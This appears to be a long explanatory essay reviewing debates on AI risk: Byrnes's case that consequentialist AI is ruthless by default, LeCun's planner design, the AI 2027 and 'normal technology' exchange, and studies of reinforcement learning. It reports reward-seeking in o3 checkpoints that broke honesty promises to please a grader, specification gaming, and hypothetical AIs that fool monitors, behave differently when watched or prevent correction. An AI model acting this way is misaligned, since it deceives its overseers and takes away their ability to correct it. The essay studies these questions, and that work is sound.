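2. Only two explanations work in practice. In imitative learning, developers train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does it. In consequentialism, the AI wants some outcome and searches for actions that bring it about.
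3. An AI that imitates people picks up their ordinary decency. A consequentialist system is ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it, and nobody knows how.
4. Only consequentialism can get far enough beyond existing human knowledge to reach superintelligence.
5. So either LLMs remain mostly imitative and some new kind of AI becomes superintelligent, or somebody makes LLMs much more consequentialist. Superintelligence is ruthless by default in both cases.

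Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI is the more likely route. He calls it brain-like AGI, meaning an AI that can do the things in step 1 because it learns and plans by reinforcement, as he believes the brain does. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, he argued that such a system could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less. If he is right, well-behaved LLMs could be in wide use shortly before AI becomes dangerous.

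Byrnes also uses the argument to divide the people often grouped together as "doomers" into two camps, a division he admits is a caricature. The larger camp includes many Anthropic employees and many members of effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible. They put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 50% if progress continues, and they worry at least as much about bioterrorism and dictatorship. They think a race or careless programmers could produce a ruthless superintelligence, but they don't expect one by default. Byrnes belongs to the smaller camp, which does expect one by default. Its motto is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its members consider even a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic.

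Well-behaved LLMs should reassure the larger group somewhat, since many of its members expect powerful AI to develop from LLMs. But the smaller group's extra pessimism was never about today's LLMs. Critics who attack "doomers" for fearing chatbots are arguing against a position neither group holds.

### Whether there are only two sources of ability

When a reader asked why step 2 included only two explanations, Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things. But he doubted that it could reach superintelligence, and he thought that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. The fact that he hasn't is reasonable evidence about the methods researchers know today, but it can't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

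The reader suggested letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best and most decent work, training the next model on that, and repeating the process. Byrnes expected the mistakes to build up until the models produced nonsense. The reader replied that a better model might notice its predecessor's mistakes. Byrnes assumed people were already trying this and said everyone would find out how far it got.

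A more serious problem is that developers already combine the two methods by training LLMs first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. Step 3 describes what each method does on its own, but the argument also needs to show what happens when a consequentialist system starts out as an imitation of a person.

Step 3 has some support from AIs that learn by imitation. Byrnes points to Bing's 2023 chatbot, Sydney, which he says learned only by imitation. It behaved badly, but he thought it was crazy in a very human way. He also agrees that people who are not sociopaths can be callous and cruel, especially towards their enemies. Imitating people may keep an AI from being utterly indifferent to them, but the AI could still be cruel.

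He bases his claim that consequentialist systems are ruthless on decades of experience with older AI. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, which he wrote in November 2026, describes a student's program for playing five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolutionary algorithm produced a player that won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Researchers have collected a long list of similar cases, which show that a strong search for a high score finds loopholes the programmer never imagined. But the tic-tac-toe player had no knowledge of people, so its behaviour can't show how a system with that knowledge would treat them.

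The human brain is the obvious counterexample to step 3. Byrnes believes it chooses actions entirely by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He answers that evolution gave people Approval Reward, while AI programmers have nothing comparable to give an AI. The reader who suggested the repeated training doubted that kindness needed a special mechanism. Early humans had to convince others that they would make good allies, and trustworthiness is hard to fake, so the easiest way to seem trustworthy was to be so. Developers could put the same pressure on an AI and watch it much more closely.

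Byrnes replied that evolution had tried many reward systems over the generations. Developers usually write one reward function, the code that scores an AI's behaviour, and train the AI on it, because they can't afford millions of full-scale training runs. He also expects a superintelligence to work out when people might be watching and behave accordingly. Even so, the human example shows that consequentialism and kindness can coexist. Step 3 therefore depends on nobody knowing how to combine them in a machine, which further research could change. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists and is looking for one.

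### The sealed box

The fictional optimist replies to step 4 that people don't go far beyond their training either, and that even world experts usually add one small step to what others have done. Byrnes agrees about individuals but not about humanity. People have had the same kind of brain since the Ice Age, and with no outside teacher they invented language, science and the modern economy.

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes turned this into a test. The test is whether millions of LLMs, left in a sealed box containing a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, could make the kind of scientific and technological progress that humanity made. He thinks LLMs as people know them could not.

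Byrnes first considers whether the new knowledge could go into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The window would then have to hold entire sciences that were absent from the model's training data. He compares this to hiring competent adults from a century before linear algebra existed, giving each of them one hour, and letting them pass notes to the next. He doubts they would ever invent the subject, because understanding such concepts well enough to add to them takes longer than an hour.

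So the models' weights would have to keep changing, and some process would have to select which ideas to keep. If the models kept the ideas they rated as correct, Byrnes expects errors to accumulate. If they kept the ideas that worked, they would be choosing ideas by their results, which is consequentialism. Over the centuries, human writing would account for less and less of what the models had learned, and the decency they had copied from it would fade.

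A commenter, Levoso, asked why a good imitation of people would not also imitate how they invent things, since a perfect copy of an Ice Age human should eventually invent writing. Byrnes replied that an LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process that turned one into the other, at least not well enough to learn a subject missing from its training. Levoso thought this meant the problem was that LLMs imitate poorly, not imitation itself. This is a good point, because it turns step 4 from a principle about imitation into a prediction about what developers can get LLMs to copy, and better methods could prove that prediction wrong.

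An AI could also be dangerous without passing the sealed-box test. Real systems can run experiments, read new research and learn from people's corrections, so an AI could be superintelligent in the usual sense while still depending on the outside world. Byrnes wrote in February, before most of AI's 2026 results in mathematics, that LLMs couldn't invent new scientific paradigms as humans can. But he also said there were legitimate reasons to worry that LLMs might cause extinction without ever becoming superintelligent in his sense.

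### How much reinforcement learning contributes

Levoso also objected that companies were giving LLMs more and more reinforcement learning, so Byrnes could no longer assume that most of their ability came from imitation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies made little further progress by scaling up text prediction, so they began giving existing models additional training with reinforcement learning. The resulting models were much better at reasoning and at pursuing objectives as agents.

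Byrnes answered in July 2026 with *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He agreed that reinforcement learning makes a huge practical difference, but argued that imitation contributes far more. One of his measures is the number of times training doubles the chance that a model completes a task:

bits = log₂(chance after training ÷ chance before training).

In his made-up example, random output would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries. Imitation raises the chance of success to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which adds only about 10 bits but turns a useless model into a useful one.

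Byrnes had other evidence that reinforcement learning had not transformed LLMs. This training usually rewards only the final answer, so if it had transformed them, the reasoning they write down before answering should have drifted into gibberish, but it was still mostly readable. In some experiments from 2025, models without this training could often solve the same problems as models with it if researchers let them try up to a thousand times. Byrnes warned that these experiments were out of date and did not use the most advanced models.

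Another team reported that reinforcement learning had given a model abilities it previously lacked, because the original model failed no matter how many times it tried. Byrnes was not convinced. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem about 36% of the time without learning any new kind of step. Someone could reasonably call that a new ability, and the disagreement would then be partly about what the term means.

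A commenter made the best criticism of Byrnes's measure, which is that some information matters much more than the rest. A model learns from text which pastry a Norwegian bakery is famous for, which has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. Its goals might take up very little information but matter enormously. Byrnes basically agreed, though he added that models also learn goals from text. For instance, a model may predict that someone who says "I'm cold" will put on a coat, and a model with access to tools can act on such predictions.

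This exchange limits what either side can conclude from how much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation. An LLM could get most of its knowledge from people while a small amount of later training determines what it tries to achieve. Byrnes finds his own conclusion worrying because, if a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning already causes obvious problems, he thinks more of it is a bad sign.

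### Whether human-like goals would last

*Foom & Doom* describes reinforcement learning as gradually diluting an LLM's decency. An optimist could accept that LLMs will become more consequentialist and still hope that they keep human-like goals, because they started as imitations of people. One of Byrnes's readers thought they were more likely than not to keep such goals. Developers already use character training, which is meant to give a model a stable personality and good values, and the reader suggested continuing it for as long as the model kept learning. The model could also interpret new experiences in light of its existing values, as people do.

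Byrnes called this an interesting idea but didn't think it would work in the sealed box. He thinks character training relies on a pattern in human writing, where someone who promises to be honest usually is. The further a model's weights drift from what it learned from people, the less reason there is to expect the pattern to hold. Developers could use an unchanging AI judge to check the model's behavior, but he expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool it.

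Simple mathematical models suggest that a decent model could either stay decent or change during reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* looks at how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. One of its themes is that a behaviour that is already common has more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common still, which means decent behaviour could persist. But the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training favours reasoning about how to get reward, even in a model that seldom did it before. The rarer this reasoning is at first, the more varied the training must be to make it dominant.

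*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether goals have to survive so much pressure. The paper takes the pessimists' worry seriously but argues that developers don't need an AI whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the extreme, and that the systems that matter most for now have intermediate abilities and could help with safety research. Byrnes replies to arguments like this that developers want AI that carries out long-term plans in inventive ways, and will keep working until they have it. In that case, the disagreement is more about what companies will choose to build than about how minds work.

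### What reinforcement learning did to o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for direct evidence of this kind of change. It tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model aim to please its grader, the automated process that scores its output, instead of doing what its developers want. This is hard to test because both aims produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

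To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers used training rather than the prompt to convey the preferences because a capable model might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised a test.

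They repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Across 14 programming tests, the late versions were also more inclined to follow the grader on harmless coding style choices. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed relatively little during training. This makes it less likely that o3 had simply become more suggestible.

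The versions of o3 in the study had not gone through safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. A small replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The amount and variety of the training may matter.

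A theory of why such habits spread would help explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to make arguments about these pressures, which have mostly been qualitative, easier to compare and test.

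*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it says that

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success.

Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some tasks, and in 20 of them it thinks about the grader. Eighteen of those 20 succeed, compared with 48 of the other 80. If training reproduced each kind of attempt in proportion to its successes, thinking about the grader would rise from 20% of attempts to 18 out of 66, or 27%, even if nobody rewarded the habit itself. Traits in a simple simulation followed this pattern, spreading if their covariance with reward was positive and declining if it was negative.

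Honesty could spread in the same way, if honest attempts succeeded more often than dishonest ones. The mathematics therefore supports neither Byrnes nor the optimists until someone measures which traits go with success in real training. The o3 experiment is one such measurement, and it supports Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning can pull an LLM away from what its developers want. It also weakens the case for trusting good behaviour. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said that honesty earned reward, and an observer who saw only those results would have thought it very honest.

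But breaking a promise to finish a programming task is very different from not caring whether people live or die. Højmark and colleagues also did not try to determine whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their results matter most to someone who expects superintelligence to grow out of LLMs, because they show a danger on that path that developers can measure and perhaps correct. The results are much less relevant to brain-like AGI, except that reinforcement learning had the kind of effect Byrnes would expect even on a system that began by imitating people.

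### LeCun's planner

LeCun holds a third view. Like Byrnes, he expects planning systems to replace LLMs, but he thinks engineers can make them safe. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes his design. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers fix part of the cost in advance, much as evolution gave animals pain and hunger. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs from experience.

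LeCun considers his design safer than an LLM because its objectives are built in. If the system acts only to meet those objectives, engineers can steer it by choosing them, and can add guardrails that penalize dangerous plans. An LLM has no module for objectives that engineers could adjust.

Byrnes thinks the danger comes from the built-in objectives. Engineers have to write them as computer code, and he says nobody knows how to write an objective about the real world that would lead to good results if a machine pursued it ruthlessly. A system that tries to get its supervisor to press an "approve" button as often as possible could do so by being helpful, but also by kidnapping her children. Having the system learn what people approve of doesn't solve the problem, because a strong search tends to find strange cases that get a high score from the learned critic but aren't what anyone wanted.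 The critic can also misjudge situations unlike any it has learned from.

LeCun and Byrnes therefore disagree more about whether engineers can correct the machine in time than about what the machine will be. LeCun would start with weak systems and fix faults as they appear. Byrnes agrees that this has worked so far, and he is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips. A programmer can easily fix a tic-tac-toe player that crashes its opponent. But Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable planner to foresee that people might correct it and to prevent them. Researchers could get some evidence by giving increasingly capable planners the same written objective and checking whether they keep to its intended meaning. Decent behaviour by LLMs can't settle the question, since neither man expects the planner to be an LLM.

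### Checking claims about systems nobody has built

Another of Byrnes's readers complained that people worried about AI were alarmed by a system they had invented to be as alarming as possible. Byrnes referred the reader to an earlier essay, but the reader did not find it helpful. The complaint is fair in that nobody can observe brain-like AGI. But people can observe reinforcement learning and planning in existing systems, and their behavior so far gives Byrnes's argument some support. The untested part of his argument is that the same tendency would persist in a system that understood the real world and the people in it.

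He named three results that could confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI purely by reinforcement learning, with no human text, and it was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a company trained an LLM until its written reasoning was unreadable in any language and it still behaved decently. He might be confused if reinforcement learning gave LLMs abilities that the original model had almost no chance of showing, however cleverly researchers sampled its answers.

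He added that being confused would fall short of changing his mind, because he might find an explanation. Companies have little reason to run the most informative of these experiments, since human text is such an easy source of ability. Still, the list gives critics something definite to look for. Optimists who rely on the good behaviour of LLMs could make a similar list, which might include results like o3's appearing in models after safety training.

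| Assumed system | What current LLM behaviour shows about it | What follows for risk |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM that still gets most of its abilities by imitating people | A good deal, because its decency would come from the same source | Misuse and human-style bad behaviour are the main worries. Byrnes doubts that it could become superintelligent, but does not rule out a catastrophe. |
| An LLM that reinforcement learning has taken far beyond human knowledge | Less and less as this training increases. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's honesty came to depend on what it expected the grader to reward, but vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. | The risk depends on whether human-like goals survive the training, which nobody yet knows. |
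| Brain-like AGI | Almost nothing, because it would not learn by imitating people | Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless someone works out how to make it care about people. |
| LeCun's planner with built-in objectives | Almost nothing, because its behaviour would depend on its cost module | LeCun thinks engineers can make it safe with the right objectives. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write them. |

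## Power in the laboratory or power in the world

Byrnes and LeCun disagree about what would go on inside a very capable AI, while other people disagree about how much the inside matters. Suppose a company builds a system that can design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon. Ruth calls the system powerful already, because she thinks anything that clever will find a way to get the drug made. Omar points out that the drug hasn't cured anyone yet, and that it still has to be tested, approved and manufactured before it can reach patients. Both agree that the system can design the drug, but Ruth treats power as a property of the system itself, while Omar thinks it also depends on the system's surroundings.

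Two essays from April 2025 start from these opposite assumptions. They came out two weeks apart by coincidence, and readers soon took them as the fast and slow sides of one debate.

### From automated research to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AIs above all to do AI research. It tracks the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power, and *AI 2027* credits them with about half of AI progress.

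In the story, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By March 2027 OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Research still goes only four times faster, because programming is no longer the bottleneck. The company then trains Agent-3 in its weaker skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running, and during 2027 its AIs overtake all humans at all tasks. The authors thought this last stage could go five times faster or slower than in the story. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later.

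They think self-improvement still has limits. In one of their examples, human researchers halve the cost of training a certain kind of model every year, until AI makes research 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. If people would have reached physical limits in five to ten years, the AIs reach them in 18 to 37 days.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, explains that this matters because the AIs become superintelligent inside a data centre, where they avoid most of the obstacles that slow automation elsewhere, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. The outside world is otherwise unchanged until the AIs start to act on it.

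### Four stages, each with a speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. They think the word "intelligence" confuses the discussion and that people should ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their reason for separating intelligence from power: modern people are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more control over the world.

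Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, from a talk for the World Bank, describe four stages by which a technology comes to have its effects, with an example of each. An LLM is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people and organisations rearrange what they do around the technology. The slides' example of this is extreme personalisation.

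Different things limit the speed of each stage. Invention depends on computing power and new ideas, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected others. Products need testing in real use. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because safety limited how fast driving could expand from one round to the next. Much of the knowledge needed for a product is also in employees' heads, where no AI can read it. Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adaptation may require new laws or the agreement of many organisations, and it can stall altogether, as in American air traffic control, which still relies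 on technology from the middle of the last century.

The total time is roughly a sum:

time to impact = invention + products + adoption + adaptation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the stages take 4, 4, 4 and 8 years, or 20 in all. If AI makes research 100 times faster, invention takes about two weeks instead of four years, and the total falls to 16 years. The time saved may be even smaller, since the stages overlap and inventors learn from how people use their products. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would object that a superintelligence would shorten the other three stages as well.

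### A crux for only one side

The AI 2027 team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mainly by Alexander. He calls self-improvement the key disagreement and finds it odd that Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as "something of a sideshow". They answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained that they had said little about self-improvement because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

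They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. So the question has some bearing on their view, though it is decisive only for Alexander.

Part of the disagreement about self-improvement is only about wording. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that research automation will increase gradually, with no single moment when everything changes. Alexander also expects no such moment, but he predicts a very steep increase and argues that a continuous change can still be dangerous when it is that steep.

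Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Alexander mainly over whether the outside obstacles would hold. Kapoor and Narayanan had used medicine as an example of caution, citing a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Alexander, who is a doctor, thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys can't both be good measures of the same thing, and without knowing whom each asked and how, a reader can't tell whether doctors have rushed to adopt AI or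 barely started.

Alexander also argues that most adopters don't matter much. In his team's scenario, the ones that matter are governments, armies and above all the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. A company with superintelligence could use it against the remaining obstacles, for example to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably doubt that an AI could be so persuasive, since they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

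The two sides also explain the slow progress of self-driving cars differently. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute it to safety, since nobody would let unproven cars loose on public roads to learn. Alexander notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and he thinks the cars took longer because AI needs far more examples than people do, which could change. One of his readers, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, questioned the comparison. New riders steer correctly without being told how, and most wouldn't believe the explanation if they heard it, so they may be using skills they already had. Even if Alexander is right about learning, the maker of a car that learned in a week would still have to convince a regulator that it was safe, which could take years of driving.

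Kapoor and Narayanan thought Alexander had replied in good faith but that his essay "mostly talks past us", because the cruxes he identified were not theirs. They declined to answer point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. Their complaint is too sweeping. It fits his discussion of forecasting much better than his argument about red tape, which concerns outside obstacles, exactly where they say the issue lies.

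They said they preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Talking live made it easier to understand each other, and knowing that someone would edit the recording before publication made it easier to ask stupid questions. Nobody measured whether either side understood the other better afterward.

### Is forecasting limited by brains or by tools?

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that some forecasting error is unavoidable because the world is partly random, and that good human teams are already close to that minimum error.

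The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes this easier to see. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's chance, given everything anyone could know at the time, is p, and the forecaster says f, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)².

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a team forecasts 60%. The team's average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. No forecaster can reduce the 0.21, so even a perfect one would beat the team by only 0.01. Chess has no such unavoidable error, and a machine that calculates far enough ahead can keep winning.

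Alexander accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level, since evolution did not select people for accurate forecasting. He also points out that the best method known keeps changing. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the limit, in 2010 the individual "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

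Alexander's reference to the savanna baffled Kapoor and Narayanan. They had devoted a section of their essay to denying that biology sets the limits of human ability, and asked whether he thought they were claiming that a time traveller from the savanna could predict elections. In their view, people forecast well because of their training, data and tools. Better data can even lower the irreducible error. If new polls let the team divide its 70% events into two equal groups, with chances of 90% and 50%, the best possible average score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. But people can read the polls as well as an AI can, so the AI won't necessarily forecast better than they do.

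Both sides therefore cite the same improvement in human forecasting. Alexander thinks it shows that people keep mistaking the current record for the limit, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it shows how much people gain from their tools. This history can't be used to settle the disagreement, because until recently no AI was good enough to compete alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that this is true by construction, because it counts a person's tools as part of the person, so any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. In 2017, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov was still arguing that a person with a computer could beat the best computer alone. According to the critique, the human partner had become useless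 about four years earlier.

The objection holds against the general claim but not against the prediction about forecasting, in which the human team has only simple tools. That prediction can therefore be tested fairly, and according to the critique, events are already going against it. The general claim could also be tested by comparing a team that uses an advanced AI with the same AI on its own. If the team does no better, the people are adding nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this has happened in chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think it will happen in relatively few other areas.

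### The workshop that found too little to disagree about

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, held a two-day workshop where Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped, although they disagreed wildly about the long run.

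Carlini then brought the two groups together and drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The writers noticed that people's different meanings for "strong AGI" had caused a lot of confusion, so they defined it as roughly "humans in the cloud". By this they meant AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper.

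With that definition, they could agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it won't be if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. These two claims had looked like opposing slogans. AI 2027 added that things might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

All of them thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. They also thought that in 2029 it might still fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and then lie about having done it. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027, considered this a close call. Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. All of them expected that AI in early 2029 would be unable to discover new science independently.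 That expectation already looked doubtful in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry.

The two sides agreed on more policy than their public quarrel would suggest. Both said that researchers had not solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it autonomous control of critical systems. They wanted independent audits, better protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also thought that it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but that it would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophic, for AI to improve rapidly in secret.

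The two sides still disagreed about how strong AGI would come about. Kapoor and Narayanan consider any kind of AGI "a joint property of the system and its environment". They don't think a company can produce it in the laboratory by making LLMs bigger, because it would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. AI 2027 treats today's models as early signs of strong AGI, which it considers more likely than not to arrive within a decade. It also treats some benchmarks, including tests of AI research skills, as important evidence of how close strong AGI is. Kapoor and Narayanan think high scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the job.

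They also disagree about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control AI without solving alignment, by monitoring it and limiting its access, and that this isn't particularly hard. AI 2027 argues that such measures will work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Alexander had compared them to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. He said the best plan against an enemy like that is to make sure it doesn't want to kill you.

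### What the definition settled

The definition of strong AGI did what Chalmers's test is meant to do. It ended these authors' argument over the word "normal" and left them with the question of whether anyone will develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years.

But Kapoor and Narayanan conceded little by accepting the conditional. A system that fits the definition learns new tasks as well as the best people do and costs less, so the obstacles they rely on have already been overcome by the time anyone deploys it. They acknowledge that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. The conditional establishes what would count as losing the argument, but not how likely either side is to lose it.

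The definition also leaves some of the original ambiguity. If OpenBrain had a model that beat top experts on every test the company could devise but had never worked outside the company, Kokotajlo could call it strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan could say that nobody knows yet, because whether it can do virtually everything people do depends partly on the world it has to work in. Both answers would fit the definition they signed. The conditional doesn't help, since it covers only a system that has been "developed and deployed", and the AI 2027 scenario is frightening largely because of what happens before the company releases anything. The agreement about secret progress comes closest to covering that case, which may make it the most useful item in the statement for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

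The statement also didn't produce two probabilities to compare. Alexander had complained that he couldn't get Kapoor and Narayanan to commit to a date for transformative AI, and had guessed one from their analogy with the Industrial Revolution, where electricity followed 50 to 100 years later. They replied that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the AI 2027 way of thinking, because they believe people's choices could lead to radically different futures. That is a reason not to write a scenario, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't give a rough probability of strong AGI by 2035, when they are willing to say what jobs will be like for the next fifty years.

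### Whether the two views can mix

Kapoor and Narayanan warn against looking for a middle position. They describe each side as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence support one another, so combining pieces of both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

The thesis of AI as Normal Technology is hard to criticise. Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as almost tautological to people who share it. They told readers not to find it more convincing because GPT-5 had disappointed, or less convincing if someone announced a breakthrough the next day. One reader asked what evidence could refute the thesis if slow and fast adoption, and small and large harms, could all count as normal.

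Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have partly said what evidence would count against their thesis in "AI as Normal Technology". Strong AGI within a decade would refute it, self-improving AI would weaken it, and an AI that clearly outperformed expert teams at forecasting would contradict one of their specific predictions. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system for abilities that could transform parts of the economy. But most of these tests concern what AI can do, while the thesis is mainly about how slowly society responds. A fuller answer would include a figure for how fast adoption would have to be to no longer count as normal, and they haven't given one.

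AI 2027 is also somewhat protected from evidence. When Alexander cites a figure for how many people use AI, he likes to add that it will never be this low again, so he can treat even a small figure as a sign of what is coming. Between April and November 2025, his colleagues pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years. Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but if the date kept moving later, that would at some point count against the theory behind it.

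The warning about mixing is also stronger than Kapoor and Narayanan's own arguments support. In the same newsletter post, they say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a person can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026, when he agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its risks in biology and computer security justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed with his conclusion but confirmed that slow adoption did not refute it, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They argue instead that society can build up its defences against misuse.

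*Second Thoughts* suggests another way to analyze the worldview, reducing the case for slow change to one prediction, that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to behave unlike past technologies, and one choice, that people will keep AI under human supervision. People could still make the careful choice if the prediction failed, and companies could carelessly hand control to mediocre systems even if it came true. Even *AI 2027* includes both fast and slow change. OpenBrain's research accelerates in late 2026, while bureaucracy and the American military's own purchasing rules slow its adoption of the company's AI.

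## How often the assumptions go unstated

The debates described so far are individual cases, mostly between well-known people, and may not be typical. Two studies have tried to measure where people who disagree about AI risk actually differ. One used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews, and the other asked AI experts what they believed.

### Taking interviews apart

On his podcast, Lex Fridman interviews scientists, executives and public figures, typically for two to three hours. Koçak and colleagues collected 1,943 conclusions that guests reached about AI in episodes 1 to 493, which begin in 2018, and had language models list the premises behind each one. A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model worked separately, and a third model compared their answers and produced a final version.

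The models sorted the premises into five types:

- A factual premise describes how things are or were. Yampolskiy says that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
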